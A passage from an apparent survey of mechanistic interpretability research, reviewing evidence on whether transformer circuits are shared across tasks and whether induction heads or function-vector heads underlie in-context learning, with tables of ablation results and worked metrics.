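| Both directions | Fails | The same connections carry different information |
| One direction | Works | A common mechanism, with extra steps for one kind of input |
| Neither direction | Works | Different routes to the same intermediate result, or an incomplete search |
| Neither direction | Fails | Separate mechanisms, provided that repeated searches on one kind of input do transfer |

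None of the studies carried out the whole procedure. Bayat Makou and colleagues came closest, but their swaps worked best in late layers and their control was easy. Rai and colleagues tested transfer in both directions without interchange interventions, and Yang and colleagues swapped activations without testing whole circuits. The missing experiment in GPT-2 small is to find a circuit for each of the two orders of names and test it on the other order.

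## Comparing circuits across tasks: reuse and specificity

We would expect a model to handle two versions of a sentence about giving a gift in much the same way, because they are so alike. A shared-circuit explanation makes a stronger claim when it covers tasks that look unrelated. It is also more useful then, because if every task had its own circuit, the full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

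### Gift sentences and coloured objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared gift sentences with questions about coloured objects. After one solved example, a prompt in the second task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads each, always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time.

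Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done, and left the MLP blocks running. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and end with heads that copy a word from the prompt. They differ in the middle. In gift sentences, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads pass the copying heads information about which object the question concerns. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to chance. It stayed at about 50 per cent when they did the same to random heads in those layers.

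Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both, an overlap of 78 per cent. Merullo and colleagues also traced two other tasks in the same model, completing a date and naming a country's capital. Those circuits shared only 17 to 25 per cent of their components with the first two. But these lower figures include MLP blocks, which the 78 per cent leaves out, and they are shares of one circuit rather than of two circuits combined. If we count only heads and use the share of the smaller circuit throughout, the colour and gift circuits overlap by 89 per cent, and the date and capital circuits overlap with them by 33 to 57 per cent. The difference is still clear, though smaller than in the published percentages. The colour task was also chosen because its solution looked similar to the one for gift sentences, so 78 per cent is not an estimate for a typical pair of tasks.

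### Switching on the missing steps

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task, but they don't help because they attend to all three colours instead of only the two wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and did the same to a "negative" head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and no previously correct answer became wrong. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5 per cent, and changing only the negative head 78.1 per cent.

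The copying heads' response is stronger evidence than the rise in accuracy. The researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong to direct the negative head's attention, which was almost bound to improve accuracy, but they did not alter the copying heads directly. The account of gift sentences predicts that inhibition heads work by redirecting the copying heads. After the intervention, the copying heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7 per cent on average, their attention to the right colour held steady or rose, and their direct contribution to the right answer's lead roughly tripled.

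Overlap alone can't show that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks. The intervention tests how the heads work together by taking a prediction from one task (if these heads attend to a word, those heads will avoid it) and checking it in the other. Predictors fitted separately to each task would give no reason to expect the prediction to hold there.

Without intervention, the inhibition heads slightly reduce performance on the colour task, since patching in their output from another prompt improved the margin by 1 to 3 per cent. The experiment therefore does not show that the model normally solves the task with the shared mechanism. That mechanism is partly a capacity that GPT-2 medium has but does not use here. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would have helped show whether the copying heads respond only to the inhibition heads.

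The overlap shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of XL's top ten heads for gift sentences also copied colours in the other task, and a fifth acted as a negative head in both. A larger model may have more heads that can perform the same function.

### Sequences and string edits

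In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found circuits in GPT-2 small for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months, with each item placed in a short phrase such as "Kyle born in February". They then tested transfer between tasks by running every circuit on every task. In the table, 100 per cent is the full model's margin between the next item and the last one shown.

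| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Gift sentences | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuits score about 80 per cent on their own tasks because the search removed components until performance was close to that threshold. Transfer is uneven, but every sequence circuit does far better than the gift-sentence circuit, which ranks the wrong item above the right one in all three tasks. This control included all the MLP blocks, so those blocks alone cannot explain the transfer, and some of the attention heads must matter too.

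Some of those heads may have little to do with sequences. Removing one head in the first layer lowered performance by 44 to 79 per cent across the three tasks. For numerals and number words, removing any other head lowered it less. Lan and colleagues think this head detects repetition in general, and their prompts repeat the same phrase. Wang and colleagues had already found the same head in the gift-sentence circuit.

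In a larger model, Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues ablated the 80 to 90 heads they had found for each kind of sequence. The model then failed on 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20 to 33 per cent after they ablated 100 random heads. They took this as a sign that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. But ablating heads that the model needs for almost every task would also do more damage than ablating random ones. To rule this out, they needed to test the ablated model on an unrelated task that it should still have been able to do.

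Transfer scores can also mislead when two tasks have mostly the same answers. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer to perform ten edits on strings of symbols and found a circuit for each, as reported in *Circuit Compositions*. On their own tasks, the circuits for edits of a single string scored above 0.94, where 1 means that a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. The circuit for swapping a string's first and last symbols also did well on copying the string. But copying and swapping give the same output except at the two ends, so a circuit that could only copy would still get most of a swapped string right. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also computed a score from just the positions where the two tasks' answers differ. Lan and colleagues' tasks avoid this problem because a numeral is never the right answer in a sequence of months.

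### Measuring consistency and specificity

All three studies found shared parts in tasks that the researchers expected to be related. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether unrelated tasks share parts just as often. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, gift sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested five models: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

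For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. They scored units with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, and with relevance patching (RelP), which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network. They ran each analysis twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (at least 229,000 per model).

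Reuse measures consistency:

$$\text{reuse} = \text{average over examples of } \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 88 per cent.

Necessity measures whether the task's circuit matters more than a random set $R$ with the same number and types of units, drawn from the rest of the model:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

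For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points of accuracy that task $A$ loses when researchers ablate task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for $A$ is the loss from its own circuit minus the average loss from the others:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \underset{B \neq A}{\text{average}}\ \Delta_A^B.$$

Here is an invented table of losses for three tasks.

| Task tested | Gift circuit ablated | Colour circuit ablated | Addition circuit ablated |
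|---|---|---|---|
| Gift sentences | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Colours | 45 | 55 | 15 |
| Addition | 5 | 10 | 70 |

Gift sentences lose 60 points without their own circuit and an average of $(50 + 10)/2 = 30$ without one of the other two, so their gap is 30 points. If every entry in the table were 60, all the gaps would be zero, as we'd expect if the three circuits consisted of parts that every task needs.

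The average can hide which tasks share a circuit, so it is better to look at the individual losses than at the gap alone. In the table, the gift and colour circuits damage each other's tasks and mostly spare addition, which is what we would expect if those two tasks shared a mechanism. Gift sentences would have the same gap of 30 if the colour and addition circuits each caused a 30-point loss on them, but there would then be no sign of a special link with colours.

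### Six tasks in five models

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

With large units, examples of the same task mostly use the same components, but ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. With neurons, the circuits are much more specific, but few neurons recur across examples of a task. Li and Subramani ablated units by setting them to zero, and found the same contrast when they used average values instead.

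The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. For a single task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. If one team finds a circuit for addition with EAP-IG and another finds one for gift sentences with RelP, we could learn almost nothing about the tasks from a low overlap between the circuits. The two methods also may not be equally good, since RelP's component circuits had a necessity of 0.11, which means that ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components.

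### How whole MLP blocks inflate the overlap

Some of this result follows from counting. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so the top 10 per cent is about 24 components. MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the circuits that EAP-IG found in the two Gemma models. If all 24 components were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 22 of them, an overlap of 85 per cent or more. High reuse is almost guaranteed for the same reason. The necessity scores for these models are also hard to trust, because the two remaining blocks are too few to form a matching random set. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks probably can't do any of the tasks, in which case the gap would be close to zero whatever the blocks do.

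The counting argument doesn't apply to the other three models. Their EAP-IG circuits were 51 to 74 per cent attention heads, and circuits for different tasks overlapped by a little under half. The specificity gaps were still only −0.6, 0.2 and 2.7 points.

Switching from components to neurons also changes both the size of the units and how much of the model researchers remove. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit had 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, or less than 1 per cent, while ablating the component circuit removed most of the MLP blocks. Larger neuron circuits were less specific. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 per cent of neurons for each example instead of the top 10 per cent, the EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Some of the apparent benefit of small units may therefore come from removing less of the model. Ablating the same number of neurons in both conditions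 would show how much.

The results for addition show that large components can be specific to one task. For each task, Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in every example's circuit and separated those exclusive to that task from those shared with another. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

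Gift sentences were a different kind of exception because ablating their neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, suggests why. The features had slightly higher reuse than neurons and about the same specificity. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the gift sentences had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each sentence's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

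Given that finding, low reuse of neurons is compatible with a single algorithm. Suppose a model applies one rule, "avoid the repeated name", in every sentence, but has different features for "John", "Susan" and "Paul". Few of the features that carry the rule would recur across sentences. A search for consistent units would discard them and keep the features for words like "gave" and "to".

### Three readings of an overlap

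In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One head attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, as heads often do when there is no information for them to move. Another attends to the digits in addition problems, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in gift sentences. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels.

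An overlap like this could mean that the tasks use a common algorithm, or that the shared components do something the model needs for any task, such as converting words into a usable form. The overlap may also appear only because the units being compared are too coarse. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. Several tests would help distinguish these explanations.

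| Test | Common algorithm | General machinery | Coarse units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the shared components and try an unrelated task | Little damage | Heavy damage | Depends on what else the components do |
| Find the neurons or features each task uses | The same ones in related tasks only | The same ones in nearly every task | Different ones in each task |
| Copy an intermediate value from one task into another | Answer changes as the algorithm predicts | No particular change expected | No particular change expected |

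Much of the overlap between tasks in MLP blocks comes from treating each block as a single unit. At the level of individual neurons, the circuits for most pairs of tasks had almost nothing in common, even though the circuits of larger components overlapped heavily. No pair shared more than 19 per cent of its neurons except the two sets of science questions, which come from the same exam collection and shared 35 to 56 per cent. This shows that the method can find shared neurons when two tasks are close enough.

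General machinery probably explains some of the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neuron circuit still reduced accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks by 26 to 31 per cent, compared with 55 to 100 per cent when the task's own circuit was ablated. So ablating even units as small as neurons does some damage across tasks, perhaps because some neurons serve every task or because any sizeable ablation disrupts the model.

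These results don't refute Merullo and colleagues, who described a mechanism in attention heads. Li and Subramani's circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they could not have included it. Merullo and colleagues also avoided the main source of inflated overlap by leaving MLP blocks out of their circuits. Their intervention resembles the last test in the table, except that they set the heads' attention by hand instead of copying a value from a gift sentence. They did not ablate the 25 shared heads and measure the effect on an unrelated task. Until someone does, the copying heads could be both a real common step and something the model uses very widely.

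Those two descriptions are compatible. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable routines for finding and combining information, which would make the shared parts worth studying in their own right. The Llama head that attends to digits, truth values and names might be one such part. But "finds the relevant words" is a much weaker explanation than "finds the repeated name and avoids it", and a shared circuit that explains only how the model finds relevant words leaves most of each task unexplained.

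Whether circuits are specific also matters to people who want to change one behaviour and leave others alone. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) taught language models new facts by adjusting only the weights inside a circuit for the relevant chain of reasoning. Scores on two general question-answering benchmarks changed by 0.10 and 0.24 per cent, compared with 0.34 and 1.24 per cent when they applied the same type of adjustment to the whole model. These small side effects don't establish that the circuits were specific. ROME, an older editing method that doesn't trace a reasoning circuit, changed the same scores by 0.06 and 0.41 per cent. A small adjustment can also change how a component responds to one fact without disturbing the component's other functions.

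### From symbols to written reports

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, partially tested a common algorithm. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the balance between the letters affected the model's preference for "yes" or "no", though neither answer was correct. They then searched for a small set of heads that accounted for this effect. Ablating the heads had to remove the effect, and patching in their average output from strings with the opposite balance had to reproduce it.

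The second task used ordinary language. The model read 16 reports about something that could be in one of two states, such as open or closed, and answered whether one state had more support than the other. Half the reports were negative ("the item is not closed"), and both state words appeared equally often, so the model couldn't answer by counting words. It got 77 per cent of the questions right.

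| Eight heads ablated | Loss of accuracy on reports |
|---|---|
| Chosen on the reports task | 15.2 points |
| Chosen only on letter strings | 8.2 points |
| Random, from the same layers | 0.8 points |

Ablating the heads chosen on letter strings did about ten times as much damage as ablating random heads, and more than half as much as ablating heads chosen for the task itself. The ablations were small and targeted single attention heads, so this result avoids the problem with whole MLP blocks. In a larger version of the experiment with three models, the loss was between 4.9 and 8.6 points.

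Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might weigh evidence or might only help to write the answer. Li and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish the two. They patched heads in the reports task with outputs from other reports, which shows that the same heads matter in both tasks but not that these heads carry the same signal.

Their tests with other answer words give some reason to suspect the writing of the answer. They chose heads using letter strings with the answers "various" and "successful", then kept those heads and changed the answers. Ablating the heads removed 77 per cent of the effect for "yes" and "no" but only 38 per cent for "cat" and "dog". The same heads met the thresholds for strong removal and reproduction in only 6 per cent of 1,024 combinations of answer pair and letter order. Those thresholds are demanding, so the heads may have had weaker effects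 in many of the other cases.

Two further experiments would separate the explanations. One is to ablate the heads chosen on letter strings while the model answers yes-or-no questions that involve no weighing of evidence, such as whether Paris is in France. If accuracy falls by about eight points on these questions too, the heads probably help to write the answer. The other is to copy the heads' outputs from a string dominated by B into a prompt whose reports favour "closed", and check whether the answer moves in the direction expected if both tasks use the same tally.

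## Watching circuits form during training: induction heads and in-context learning

It is hard to tell from a finished model how its circuits formed, so researchers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and record when each component takes on its role and when each ability appears. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to argue that one small circuit may account for most in-context learning in language models. This is the best-known claim that a shared circuit underlies a broad ability, but later evidence supports only a narrower version of it.

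In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains some solved examples, as in "Greece: Athens; China: Beijing; Egypt:", and they count how often the model answers correctly. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text when it has more preceding text. Their measure, the token-loss difference, is how much the loss falls between the 50th token of a text and the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

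### How an induction head works

To predict "B" when "A" returns after "A B", an induction head needs help from a previous-token head. The circuit works in three steps:

1. When the model processes "B", a previous-token head in an early layer looks one place back and adds the information "A came before me" to the residual stream at "B".
2. When the model reaches the second "A", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position marked "A came before me", and finds "B".
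3. The induction head copies "B" to the current position, which raises the logit for "B" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred in training, so it isn't a memorised table of common phrases. To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. They then measure how strongly each head attends, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current token in the first. An ordinary one-layer model can't contain this circuit, because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

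### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and offered six arguments, which differ greatly in strength.

| Evidence | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just as in-context learning improves | Correlational | All sizes |
| A change to the architecture shifts the timing of both | Intervention | Mainly small |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Small only |
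| Some of the heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Selected examples | Large |
| The weights show how the heads work | Mechanistic | Small, without MLP blocks |
| Small and large models develop in similar ways | Analogy | Large |

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models showed neither change. The models' predictions also changed as we would expect from copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until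 then.

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues made induction easier to learn. They let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. The key at "B" can then include information about "A" without help from an earlier layer. If induction is the main mechanism, one-layer models should now become capable of in-context learning, and they did. Deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

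The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablating these heads also reduced the difference in small models with MLP blocks, but that result is harder to interpret because later blocks may depend on the heads' output. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models. They instead gave examples, such as a head in a 40-layer model that copies random sequences and also, in a passage repeated in English, French and German, attends to the matching word in the earlier language.

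"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning by model type. For small models the evidence is causal, and the paper rates it strong for those without MLP blocks and medium for those with them. For large models it rates the evidence as medium, and that evidence is only correlational.

### How a common cause can mimic a mechanism

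Olsson and colleagues also identified the main alternative explanation. During this window, a model may learn to combine heads in different layers, which would make many mechanisms possible, including induction.

Suppose induction heads are one of ten mechanisms that all depend on combining layers and contribute equally to in-context learning. If a model learns to combine layers after 3 billion training tokens, all ten could appear at once. Induction heads would then form exactly when in-context learning improves, but account for only a tenth of the improvement. Ablation would show this, because removing the induction heads would leave nine-tenths of the ability intact. Changing the keys gives weaker evidence than ablation, because it would help any mechanism that needs to know the preceding token.

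Repeating the observation in more models doesn't remove the problem. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the length of the training texts and the number of texts processed in each update predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer, the time these heads take to form grows with the square of the text length. Models of different sizes trained with the same settings should therefore form induction heads at about the same time. If another mechanism's timing depends on the same settings, it will coincide with induction heads in all of these models.

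Later ablations show that induction heads matter in larger models, at least for recall. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after recalling one item in a list, would recall the next. It was 0.98 normally, 0.90 with 50 random heads ablated, and 0.28 with 50 induction heads ablated. But serial recall is very close to what induction heads do by definition, so this result is weak evidence about tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

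### Function-vector heads

A model can't complete "Greece: Athens; China: Beijing; Egypt:" by copying, because "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt. In 2023, two groups found that a model's activations on such prompts contain a compact signal for the task, called a function vector. If researchers add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often performs the task anyway. The attention heads that carry the signal are called function-vector heads.

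Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

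$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

Here $a$ is the head's output, $\bar a$ is its average on intact prompts for the task, and $y$ is the right answer. The top 2 per cent of heads on this score did not overlap with the top 2 per cent of induction heads in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector score, so an experiment that ablates the strongest induction heads can also remove some of the function-vector signal.

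Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They chose the heads on one set of tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

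By contrast, induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than function-vector heads did in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues' findings therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two abilities that depend on different heads.

Function-vector heads do not fully explain few-shot learning either. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on sequences that follow an abstract pattern such as ABA. Adding a function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. When the researchers also ablated nine later heads that retrieve the answer, accuracy was only 13 per cent. The function vector indicates which rule to apply, but the model needs other heads to apply it.

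The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model gets its depth. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with "grown" models, which start shallow and repeatedly duplicate some of their layers during training, and "looped" models, which run the same layers several times. Ablating the heads that ranked highest for induction reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary ones. Function-vector heads remained important in all three kinds.

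### Heads that change roles

In checkpoints of the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared. Ablations of the finished models suggest that function-vector heads contribute more to few-shot accuracy, although the start of the rise alone would point to induction heads.

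Both could be right about different stages of training. Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They favor the conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. The alternative is that these heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, which the first conjecture doesn't explain, and the second doesn't explain why function-vector heads with little induction should matter so much.

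Ablating a finished model can't show which components it needed to learn a task, because a component that was essential for learning may be unnecessary afterward. The components behind an ability can also change while the ability stays constant. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction in three models of about a billion parameters. Induction appeared early in all three and persisted, but some of the dominant induction heads later stopped showing the induction pattern and other heads took over.

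A training history can also show that similar heads have a common origin. In the grown models, Kapl and colleagues traced most of the strong induction heads to heads that already performed induction when the model was shallow and were copied when its layers were duplicated. Finding many such heads in the finished model is therefore not evidence that the mechanism developed separately many times during training.

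Models can also acquire an in-context ability in several phases, with a different circuit in each. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi et al., 2025) found this in models trained to infer a task from examples and then answer a query.

### Training without copying

To find out whether in-context learning can develop without induction heads, researchers have to intervene in training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the reward for copying. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the pair out of the loss. The second time "Mrs Dursley" appeared, for example, the model gained nothing by predicting "Dursley". This excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss.

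They trained two models with a billion parameters each from the same random start, one normally and one without this reward. They then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a capital or translating a word. The right answer can still appear in the examples by chance in some of these tasks, so they also ran a version of the tasks that prevented this.

| Test | Normal training | Without reward for copying |
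|---|---|---|
| Repeating random sequences, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with an induction score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Choosing the first of three words in a list | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| 34 tasks, ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 tasks, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model without the reward lost most of its ability to copy but kept about the same average accuracy on the 34 tasks. Function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for these tasks. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. It repeated random sequences 93.5 per cent of the time at step 5,000, so training on fewer tokens can't explain the loss of copying.

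The altered model's apparent advantage in the last row calls for caution, because its training also taught it to avoid repeating itself, which helps when the right answer is never in the prompt. In the sentiment task, a model that copied labels would fail when the right answer was kept out of the examples. Under that condition, the normal model scored 2.7 per cent and the altered one 36.8 per cent, but with ordinary examples the normal model led by 64.6 per cent to 17.4. Translation is a fairer test because the right answers hardly ever appear in the examples, so both versions of the task gave the same scores. The altered model was slightly ahead, with 6.1 per cent against 4.3, though both scores are very low.

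The experiment is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need the sudden formation of many induction heads, but it leaves open whether few-shot learning needs some induction. By the end of training, the altered model's accuracy on random repetition was 66 per cent lower than the normal model's, so some copying survived. A stricter version, which also excluded pairs similar to earlier ones, reduced that accuracy by 89 per cent. This stricter model averaged 12.8 per cent on the 34 tasks with the right answer kept out, against 15.1 per cent for the normal model. But it trained on less than half of the tokens, so it may not have learned other useful things. The main results come from one random start, although two further starts and a larger model showed similar trends.

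Şahin and colleagues also explained why the original correlation was so strong. They recalculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that copying could not predict. On those tokens, the normal model no longer showed a sudden improvement, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the altered model's. The sudden change Olsson and colleagues saw was therefore mostly an improvement in copying, which induction heads would be expected to produce.

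Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by inserting random sequences followed by exact copies into the training text, most often at the start, while keeping total computation fixed. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. With one billion parameters, the best variant averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, against 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text, which did best on simpler tasks such as changing or selecting words. Ablating the strongest induction heads harmed the models trained only on natural text most. The extra copying data seems to have produced more redundant heads rather than a mechanism the model relied on more.

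Suppressing copying doesn't create a missing ability either. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) continued training a 360-million-parameter model while penalising ten of its heads for attending to a wrong answer that the model tended to copy. The heads' attention to that answer fell almost to zero, but the model still never produced the right answer.

A more precise experiment would change when induction heads form and test whether the timing of function-vector heads shifts too. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) offers a way to do this. Giving extra weight to repeated patterns early in training delayed or prevented induction heads, but doing so in a later window made them form sooner. If function-vector heads formed at their usual time in both cases, the stepping-stone conjecture would look much less likely.

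### A map of words, or copying?

Induction heads explain less of few-shot learning than researchers had hoped, though they may explain more in another dispute than researchers first thought.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the last, and measured how much probability the model gave to valid next words. As the walk grew longer, accuracy rose. The model's average activations for the 16 words also came to form a grid when projected onto two dimensions. To measure this, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours have similar activations:

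$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose rapidly. They concluded that the model first works out the structure of the grid and then uses it to predict the next word.

They had considered copying as an explanation. On larger graphs, they calculated how accuracy would rise if the model could use a word perfectly after it had appeared once or twice, and neither curve matched the model's actual accuracy. But this rules out only perfect copying, and a real induction circuit may need a pair to appear many times before it predicts the second word confidently.

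Arditi (2026) argued in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the familiar induction circuit is enough for a model to predict a valid next word in the walk. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, it must be a neighbour of "apple", so predicting "bird" the next time "apple" appears is always valid. Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of attention heads to zero.

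| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Grid pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

The results suggest that previous-token heads are a common cause. They supply the information that induction heads need and also produce the grid pattern as a by-product. If the model used the grid pattern to make its predictions, preserving the pattern should have preserved more of the accuracy.

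They could do so by mixing each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over a long walk, the activation for word $i$ becomes roughly

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $e_i$ is the word's original vector and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, and a clear grid appeared. No knowledge of the whole grid went into the calculation.

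Arditi acknowledges that the toy model doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. Real heads also transform what they copy instead of simply adding one word's vector to another's.

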